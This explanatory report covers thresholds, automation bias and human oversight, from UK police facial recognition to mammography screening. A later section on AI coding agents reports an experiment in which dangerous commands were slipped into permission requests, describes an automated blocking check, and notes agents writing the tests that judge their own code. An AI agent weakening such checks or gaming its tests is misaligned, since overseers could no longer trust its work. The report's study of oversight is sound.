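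The Home Office says about 25,000 searches are run each month. At the lower threshold, 56% of them return possible matches, which gives staff about 14,000 sets to review. At the higher threshold, 14% do, which gives them 3,500. If one review takes ten minutes, the higher threshold cuts the work from about 2,300 hours a month to 580, or from roughly fifteen full-time staff to four. The forces wanted the other 10,500 results back and did not object to the workload. They said that at the higher threshold a once effective tactic "returned results of limited benefit".

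Whether they were right depends on how many of the 10,500 results contained the correct face, and the published figures do not include that number. The laboratory's test allows a rough estimate. Every threshold up to 0.90 kept at least 92% of the correct matches. If the higher police threshold did too, correct matches appeared in at most about 15% of searches before the change, and nearly three-quarters of the 14,000 monthly results contained only wrong faces. This estimate probably makes the higher threshold look better than it was. The laboratory used clear photographs, whereas even correct matches get low scores when the image is a blurred still from CCTV, so the forces may have lost many real leads.

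The police and the Home Office defended the lower threshold on several grounds. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts detection at over 99% at the setting police use, if the person is in the database. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must both compare the faces. They may treat a match only as intelligence, and no one may act on it without other evidence. Police had reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office had bought a new algorithm. In a statement carried by DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database said the decision to return to the original threshold was "made to best protect the public from those who could cause harm".

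Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, responded by asking whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and added that wrong matches waste police time. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

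The detection figure is a weaker defence than it looks, because in the laboratory's table detection passes 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where false matches and the differences between groups become substantial. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say what threshold they use, but their own claim suggests that it is no higher than about 0.80. The real database is also about a hundred times the size of the one in the test, which makes false matches even more likely.

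Updating the software was another possible remedy besides changing the threshold. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9, and Cognitec said that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. If so, an update would have increased d′. The two thresholds that police chiefs were choosing between in the autumn of 2024 only offered different trade-offs between false matches and missed matches on the old version.

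Few outsiders could take part in that choice. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, and the final test report dates from April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, which carries ministers' answers to questions in Parliament. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before it responded. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

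### What inspectors found in 2026

The Home Office had asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to examine these searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the *Guardian*, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and some acted without making enough other enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Users also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

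These findings weaken the case for the low threshold, because that case relied on people removing the software's errors. They do not show how often the checks failed. Whether people are good at rejecting a false match between similar faces is a separate question.

The volume of results seems to have grown. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectors' figures as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with 74% returning at least one possible match. That is about 18,000 sets of results a month, compared with 14,000 at the earlier rate of 56%. A lower threshold could explain the rise, but so could a larger database, different search pictures or a different way of counting, and outsiders cannot tell which without a published threshold.

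The replacement algorithm was due to enter service in 2026. The inspectors found that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, so they were probably examining the old algorithm. The Home Office said police can use the new one "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm also had such settings for false matches, at thresholds of 0.85 and above, but police forces got the threshold lowered. The new software will perform as described only if someone keeps it at the settings that passed the test.

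### How Essex settled on 55

Essex Police began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024, using Corsight software. The force's impact assessment set a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false alerts spread evenly across groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, Big Brother Watch and others objected that this number came from a test of another company's product. That test, Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), evaluated NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use.

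Sims, reporting the Met's response to that test, gives a detection rate of 89% and a false alert rate of 0.017% for NEC's product at a threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false alerts rose at 0.58 and 0.56, and that the imbalance between groups became statistically significant. These thresholds do not carry over to Corsight's software, which produced the same two rates in the laboratory's later test at a threshold of 55 with a watchlist of 18,000. An organisation can copy an error tolerance from another product's test, but it has to find the matching threshold for its own software.

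Essex commissioned two studies of the software it used. The University of Cambridge sent paid actors past the force's cameras and found that, at a threshold of 55, the system detected 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It was more likely to detect men than women, and Black participants than people from other groups, and the difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant. The force paused deployments while it waited for the other study, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that it did so because of potential accuracy and bias risks. The other study, by the National Physical Laboratory, came three months later. Detection ranged from 94% for Black men to 86% for white men, and the laboratory did not find the differences between groups statistically significant.

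Both studies found false alerts to be very rare. With the same supplier and the same threshold, the detection rate was 51% in the Cambridge study and 89% in the laboratory's. The laboratory's footage came from London and Cardiff, and both studies found that conditions at the site affect detection. In terms of signal detection theory, the threshold was the same but the distribution of scores for real cases shifted. The typical listed person in the Cambridge study scored almost exactly 55, so about half fell below the threshold, while most in the laboratory's footage scored well above it. Essex should probably expect a detection rate closer to 51% wherever its streets resemble the Cambridge set-up.

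Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* reports that the force asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, about possible thresholds. Taylor advised against going below 50 without an exceptional operational need, and against going above 55 because the system would miss dangerous offenders. The force could go down to 51, but Taylor thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" an extra 0.23% in false alarms.

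Whether the extra identifications justify the extra false alerts depends on the length of the watchlist, which the force's account does not give alongside the numbers. Suppose both figures are percentage points and, as before, five listed people walk past in a crowd of 20,000. Lowering the threshold to 51 would identify one more person in about every 12 such crowds. An extra 0.23% in false alerts would mean about 46 in each crowd, or roughly 540 for every additional person identified. But the 0.23% appears to come from the laboratory's test list of 180,000 pictures, on which the false alert rate at 55 was 0.17%. Scaled to a list of 18,000, there would be about 54 false alerts for every additional person identified, and for a list of 1,800 about five. Five might be acceptable if an operator dismisses most of them at the screen.

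Essex also consulted its independent data ethics committee, which advised the force to draw on both studies rather than choose between them. The force then confirmed a threshold of 55, the setting at which the Cambridge researchers had tested the system. Essex also reviewed its past alerts, interventions and arrests and found no disparity between groups. This is weak reassurance, because the disparity the Cambridge study found was in detection, and those records don't include the people the system missed.

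Still, the public can reconstruct the Essex decision. The force named its adviser, published the alternatives with their numbers and explained why it had rejected them. Nobody outside the police and the Home Office can do the same for the Police National Database.

### Who can hold the right to change it

An operator may have complete authority over every alert but no influence over which cases trigger one. Raising the threshold sends fewer cases to the operator, while lowering it adds doubtful cases and leaves less time for each case. Whoever sets the threshold therefore makes part of the decision on every case before an operator sees it.

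Whoever sets the threshold also decides, knowingly or not, how much one kind of error matters relative to the other. In the database case, the police forces gained from extra leads, while the people in the custody photographs risked wrongful investigation and had no say. The forces' complaint about lost leads was legitimate evidence about one kind of error, but it prevailed in one month because nobody with equal standing spoke for the people affected by the other kind.

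| Who sets the threshold | What they know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the scores behave | Has no knowledge of the base rate, the staff or the harm an error does, so the default reflects none of them |
| Individual operator | The cases in front of them | Two operators treat the same person differently, and nobody can reconstruct why |
| Unit or force that acts on the alerts | Local conditions and workload | Gets the credit for correct alerts and bears little of the cost of false ones |
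| National body or ministry that runs the system | Results from every site | May give way to its users, and can keep the number secret |
| Outside regulator | The law and the public's complaints | Depends on others for test results, and may be slow |

Splitting the right to set the threshold works better than giving all of it to one holder. A body that does not benefit from the alerts can set the error tolerance, limiting each kind of error and the differences between groups. The organisation that runs the system then chooses a threshold within those limits. Operators can report problems but cannot change the threshold. The College of Policing's guide level for false alerts is a partial tolerance because there is no equivalent for missed cases.

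Britain may soon have a body that could set such limits. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announces a statutory framework and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, though the proposals are still high-level. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO found inconsistent compliance among police forces and asked for clearer senior oversight, accountability and training.

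### What a change should require

Before anyone moves a threshold, up or down, the organisation should have:

- measured rates for both kinds of error at the old and new settings, broken down by group, from a test of its own software version with pictures or records like its own;
- an estimate of how many alerts a day the new setting will produce, and of whether staff can check them properly;
- a stated cost ratio, or at least a sentence such as "we accept up to 20 more false alerts to find one more real case";
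- approval from a named person outside the unit whose results depend on the alerts, and notice to the regulator;
- a dated entry in a log with the old value, the new value and the reason;
- a date for review, and the result that would lead to a reversal.

Operators need to know about the change too, so that they can restart their tally of correct alerts.

An emergency may justify acting first and completing the remaining steps later. Raising the threshold within weeks of learning about a serious bias was a reasonable precaution. The council could then have run both settings side by side and drawn a random sample from the results that appeared only at the lower one. There were 10,500 of these a month, and by following up 400, investigators would have learned the share of correct matches to within about five percentage points. The council could then have estimated how many real leads it was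 losing at the higher threshold.

Even police forces can publish their thresholds, as the Met's deployment records show. A government log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead, where the system scanned 2,038 faces over three days and raised no alerts. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because a claimant who knew the threshold might be able to stay just below it. An auditor can still see it.

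### Signs of a badly set threshold

Cases that score just above the threshold are the most informative about whether it is set correctly. If missing a real case is as bad as 50 false alerts, about one in 50 of these borderline alerts should prove correct. If half of them do, the threshold is too high, and there are almost certainly many real cases just below it. If staff have checked 1,000 of them and found no real cases, the threshold is too low. This test requires only a record of scores and outcomes.

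Overall alert figures are harder to interpret. When nearly every alert is correct, the system may be excellent, or the threshold may be so high that only the most obvious cases pass it. A test with known cases, such as staff volunteers in a crowd or old frauds mixed in with new claims, can show which is true. When staff dismiss nearly every alert, the threshold may be too low, or real cases may have become rarer since it was set. A growing backlog usually means that whoever chose the threshold did not account for the time staff need to review alerts.

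Other signs are visible in the paperwork. The threshold may be the supplier's default, or it may match a figure from a different product's test, as in the Essex impact assessment. It may also have stayed the same despite a new software version, a much longer list or a move to another site. An auditor can ask the responsible manager what the threshold is, when it was last changed and who approved the change. A manager who cannot answer has left the system's most important setting to somebody else.

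## Dividing decisions between staff and system

After setting a threshold, an organisation must also decide what happens when a score passes it. The system may refer the case to an operator, recommend a decision, act unless someone objects, or act without waiting for objections.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the usual starting point. It splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. The Western Australian police automated gathering and analysis almost completely and left choosing and acting to people, while a speed camera that issues its own fines automates all four functions.

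For the third function, choosing what to do, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person gets no help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows it to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person hears about it afterwards. Most systems that staff work with fit one of four arrangements:

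| Arrangement | What the operator must know | Time the operator needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system filters and the operator decides (roughly levels 2–3) | How to judge a case from scratch, and what kinds of case the filter tends to drop | Enough for a full judgement of every case shown | Real cases that the filter drops never reach anyone |
| The system recommends and the operator approves (4–5) | When recommendations tend to be wrong, and which facts the system lacks | Enough to form a separate view of each case | Operators approve out of habit, or a backlog builds up |
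| The system acts unless the operator vetoes (6) | The same, plus how to stop the action | Less than the veto period | Silence counts as consent, so errors get through when staff are busy |
| The system acts alone (7–10) | How it behaves over many cases, and how to halt it and undo its actions | None per case, but regular time for samples and outcomes | The same error repeats until someone notices the pattern |

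Approval and veto can look identical on the screen, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose a benefit office's system proposes to suspend 200 payments an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, so one operator can check 30 an hour. If suspension needs approval, the other 170 claimants keep their money and the queue grows. If the system acts after an hour without a veto, it suspends those 170 payments unchecked. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, eight or nine people an hour would lose money because of errors nobody checked. A veto makes more sense where delay does more harm than a wrong action and staff can easily reverse the action, as when a bank blocks a suspicious card payment.

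When a system acts alone, people still have work to do, but they look for patterns instead of checking single cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy and retraining the software. They also list three things that oversight can achieve, in order of difficulty: people can take over when the system fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Managers often justify an operator's post by citing the third.

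### The rule for combining two judgements

Suppose the system misses 10% of real cases, the operator misses 20%, and each wrongly flags 5% of the items that are not real cases. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely to miss a case the system missed than any other.

If the organisation acts when either the operator or the system flags a case, it misses only the cases that both miss, which are 10% × 20% = 2% of real cases. If it acts only when both flag a case, it catches 90% × 80% = 72% of real cases and misses 28%. The first rule produces more false alerts, in 1 − (95% × 95%) = 9.75% of cases that are not real, compared with 5% × 5% = 0.25% under the second.

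The choice between these rules is itself a threshold. Each case collects zero, one or two flags, and the organisation decides how many are enough. For 10,000 benefit claims, 100 of them fraudulent, the options are:

| Rule | Frauds missed | Honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if both flag | 28 | 25 |
| Follow the system | 10 | 495 |
| Follow the operator | 20 | 495 |
| Act if either flags | 2 | 965 |

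Acting on the system's flag alone, rather than requiring both the system and the operator to flag a claim, finds 18 more frauds but flags 470 more honest claims, or about 26 for each extra fraud. Acting when either flags a claim finds another eight frauds and flags another 470 honest claims, or about 59 for each extra fraud. An office that considers a missed fraud worse than 59 false alerts should act when either flags, and one that considers it less bad than 26 should require both. Between those values, the best of these rules is to follow the system and ignore the operator, even though the operator's errors are independent of the system's and before counting the cost of the operator's time.

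Not every office can choose freely which rule to use. A "blinkered" operator, such as the one at a live facial recognition screen, sees only the cases the system flags and so can apply only the "both" rule.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call the two rules "diagnostic alertness" and "diagnostic skepticism", and note that skepticism suits rare conditions and alertness common ones. They also consider operators who settle each disagreement on its merits, which is what most organisations expect of staff. If operators always keep a judgement they share with the system, only disagreements can change the result.

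If a system is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the operator's first judgement is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 260 cases. The system is right in 180 of those and the operator in 80. An operator who always follows the system makes 900 correct decisions, while one who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin makes 850 on average. An operator who overrides the system in 60 of the 80 cases where it is wrong, and in only 30 of the 180 where it is right, makes 930. If a wrong yes and a wrong no matter equally, the operator and system together make more correct decisions than the system alone only when more than half of the operator's overrides are correct.

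That gain depends on someone recognising the cases in which the system is wrong, so a general policy such as "trust whichever is more accurate overall" cannot produce it. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap": where the algorithm was much stronger than the doctors, the doctors corrected it less, and the possible gain from working together shrank.

### When both make the same mistakes

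In practice, operator and system errors are rarely independent. A blurred picture is hard for both software and people, and a carefully forged document may fool both. If the operator misses half of the frauds that the system misses, instead of a fifth, the "either" rule misses 5% of fraud instead of 2%. If the operator misses all of them, the rule misses 10%, the same as the system alone.

Correlation does similar damage to the "both" rule. Suppose the operator still flags 5% of honest claims overall but wrongly flags 40% of those that the system has wrongly flagged. The rule then produces false alerts on 2% of honest claims, eight times the rate under independence. In each case the rule loses much of the benefit for which the organisation chose it. (The other error falls a little. The "both" rule misses 25% of fraud instead of 28% when the operator shares half of the system's misses.)

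Operators and automated systems can make the same mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may rely on the same literature, datasets or assumptions, in which case their agreement confirms very little. An operator who sees the system's answer first may also drift towards it, and AI that reads the operator's notes may drift towards the operator's answer. An organisation can measure the overlap by having operators judge a sample of known cases without the system's output, then counting how many of the system's misses they also miss.

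### What experiments found about joint performance

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, updating the same team's 2024 meta-analysis. The 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with AI that classified or predicted instead of generating text. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

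The update covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the first analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI at about the 70th percentile of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI by itself, so the second result rests on much less evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, the two analyses used different methods and different generations of AI, so they are unlikely to both be wrong in the same direction.

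The 2024 results and the update seem to disagree on one point. In 2024, combinations did best relative to the stronger partner alone when people were better than the AI. In the update, which compared people with and without the AI's help, people gained most when the AI was better. Both results can hold, because people who are weaker than the AI can improve a lot with its help and still do worse than the AI would alone.

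Results were also better in experiments that divided the task between people and AI than in those that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

A recent medical trial had doctors and AI analyse the same cases and varied which went first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. One group saw the analysis of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical references, then pasted their answers into the system for a second opinion. In both groups the software could set out where doctor and AI agreed and differed. Two graders marked the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps without knowing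 who had produced each answer.

Doctors scored 75% with references only, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group with AI. The three-point gap between the two AI groups was not significant either, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by about nine points.

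The AI's second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's answers, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to disregard them in its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A manager who wants two separate judgements should keep the operator's answer out of the system until the system has produced its own.

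After the second opinion, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. However, the doctors had the same written file as the AI, and the cases came from an exam-style exercise with a model that is now old.

### Letting the system decide how many people look

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested using AI to determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. About 106,000 women in the trial had either this standard reading or a reading with AI support, and Gommers and colleagues reported the results in the *Lancet* in January 2026. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists also saw the areas the AI had marked as suspicious, and they decided whether to call a woman back.

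With AI support, screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings, which is about what you would expect if two people still read one scan in eight and one person read the rest.

In terms of the four functions, the software did part of the analysis and decided how much human attention each scan would get, while people kept the decision about the patient. This division improved detection and reduced labour because the second radiologist spent their time on the scans where cancer was most likely. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, considers better reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far.

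One weakness of this arrangement is that a cancer the software scores low gets one reader instead of two, so people look least closely at the cancers the software misjudges. The trial found no sign that this outweighed the benefits, but another clinic with different software would have to check. The trial also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software.

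### Who should have the last word

Doctors argued over that last point in August 2026, after the journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. The essay argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who stays involved to correct its errors is likely to make the results worse.

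Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a comparison in which an OpenAI model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. Its other evidence includes the 2024 meta-analysis and research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, which seems strongest among highly trained experts. The article draws a parallel with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers.

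The essay concedes that most of this evidence comes from simulated cases, and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example on cases with atypical features. Two of its authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. The American College of Physicians wants AI only in a supporting role. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji called a prediction bold and thought medicine's decades of work on quality improvement gave reason for caution.

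A higher average score is not enough reason to give either the operator or the system the final say in every case. In the example of 1,000 cases, the operator was wrong twice as often as the system but could still improve on its results, provided that most overrides were correct. Overrides are most likely to be correct when the operator knows something that the system does not. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example, a formula predicts very well who goes to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction for that person. Chess is a poor guide here because the human and the computer can both see the whole board, whereas a doctor in the room may notice something missing from the patient's records, such as confusion about which pills they take.

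The essay is more convincing about work in which the operator and the system read the same file. There the operator has no extra information, so correct overrides have to come from better judgement, and the system's judgement is assumed to be usually better. An organisation could reasonably let the system's answer stand in such cases, unless the operator can name a relevant fact that the system lacked. It would then check how often those overrides proved right and widen or narrow the exception accordingly. There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge, since someone may have to explain the decision to the person it affects, and the law may require human oversight.

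### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Before a conflict arises, staff have to know how decisions are divided between them and the system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing with two pilots were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the order. Both aircraft descended and collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

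The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS or both had obeyed the controller. Under TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. Under the controller's orders, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

German accident investigators found that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. The controller had no display of the orders TCAS was giving. The year before, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after a similar conflict.

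The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them the opposite. This makes sense in the last seconds before a collision, when the devices on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions and no one has time to weigh them against the controller's. The controller keeps final authority in ordinary traffic. A hospital or benefit office usually has more time, but it needs the same kind of rule wherever two people act on one case. If a fraud system freezes a payment that a caseworker has just approved, the caseworker and the payments team should already know which instruction takes precedence, and each should be able to see what the other has received.

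### Approving, watching or reviewing an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The person in charge can approve each step, watch and interrupt, or leave the decisions to the agent and review the finished work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and need not raise it whenever the agent becomes more capable.

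A person has the most formal control when they must approve every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In an experiment, the company also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through a coding session, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* discusses the same problem as "approval fatigue".

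Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it allowed. Under an "either" rule, person and check together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the person would have added about half a percentage point while being constantly interrupted. The testers were paid, worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer without pausing. Real users may do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far better to change the conclusion about routine approvals.

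In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. The agent goes ahead with actions that the check classifies as safe. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to asking the user. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, stay blocked even if the user asks for them. To proceed, the user has to leave this mode or run the command personally. Like the TCAS rule, this settles in advance whether the person or the system takes precedence. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

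Careful people can also approve actions by habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% against 43%). The freedom that developers gave agents also varied far more between developers than between tasks. If a firm leaves this setting to individuals, practices will therefore vary for reasons that have little to do with the risk of the work.

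Watching an agent and interrupting it resembles the veto arrangement, and it depends on someone paying attention at the right moment. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that developers interviewed in mid-2025 rarely did this. The study interviewed only 17 developers, 12 of them from one large technology company, and they tended to give agents small tasks that finished quickly. When they looked at an agent's log, they mostly skimmed it, and some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long.

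Most of their effort went into reviewing finished work, which can be difficult when there is a lot of it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. A colleague who reads 400 lines an hour would need 25 to 50 hours to review a week's output. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the agent wrote or changed the tests, they may well contain the same errors as the code, and passing them is then little evidence that the code is correct.

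People seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A plan arrives once, before any work is done, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. The developers in the interviews likewise agreed on a design with the agent and split the work into small pieces, partly to make later review manageable. It therefore makes sense for people to review the plan and the few irreversible actions, and to leave routine permissions to an automated check.

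A review of the finished code still cannot show everything the agent did. The code may look normal even if the agent read a file of passwords or deleted a customer table while writing it. Only a record of its actions would show this, and just 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited the agent's actions.

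## Helping staff notice when the system is wrong

Most ways of dividing work between staff and system rely on staff to notice the system's errors. Staff can miss these errors in several ways, which need different remedies.

Automation bias takes two forms. Acting on a wrong output is an error of commission, and missing a real case because the system raised no alert is an error of omission. Complacency means looking less carefully because the system has been reliable. It often leads to automation bias, but an operator can also study two faces closely and still let the system's answer sway their judgement. The opposite mistake is to ignore good alerts. Researchers call it disuse when people underuse a reliable aid, and alert fatigue when people respond less to alerts because most of the many they receive are false.

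| Fault | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|
| Acting on a wrong output | Confirmed alerts that later checks prove false |
| Missing what the system did not flag | Real cases that surface later, with no alert and no note from the operator |
| Complacency | Shorter review times, and fewer errors caught in tests with known cases |
| Ignoring good alerts | Dismissed alerts that later prove correct |

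### Why a reliable system is hard to check

People often miss things they rarely see. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants missed 25% of the pairs that showed different people when such pairs made up half of the total, and nearly 50% when they made up only 10%.

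When a system rarely makes errors, its operator may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and the operator catches 75, so 25 get through. A better system makes only ten, and the operator, who now seldom sees an error, catches five. Fewer errors get through, but the operator's check contributes much less. If a software update then brings the errors back up to 100 and the operator still catches only half, 50 will get through, twice as many as with the original system. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warned of this problem in an editorial on mammography. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Clauser thinks even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update.

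Some of this deference is reasonable, but it becomes complacency when the operator stops looking for evidence that the system is wrong. If overriding a correct output is as bad as accepting a wrong one, an operator who knows that one output in 100 is wrong should override only on evidence at least 99 times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right.

### Following a wrong suggestion

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed an AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

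| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include any benefit from correct ones, and the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% correctly alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, therefore treats the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not as an estimate of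 how often it does so in routine screening.

Later experiments also found that skill in the task offers some protection against the system's errors. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%.

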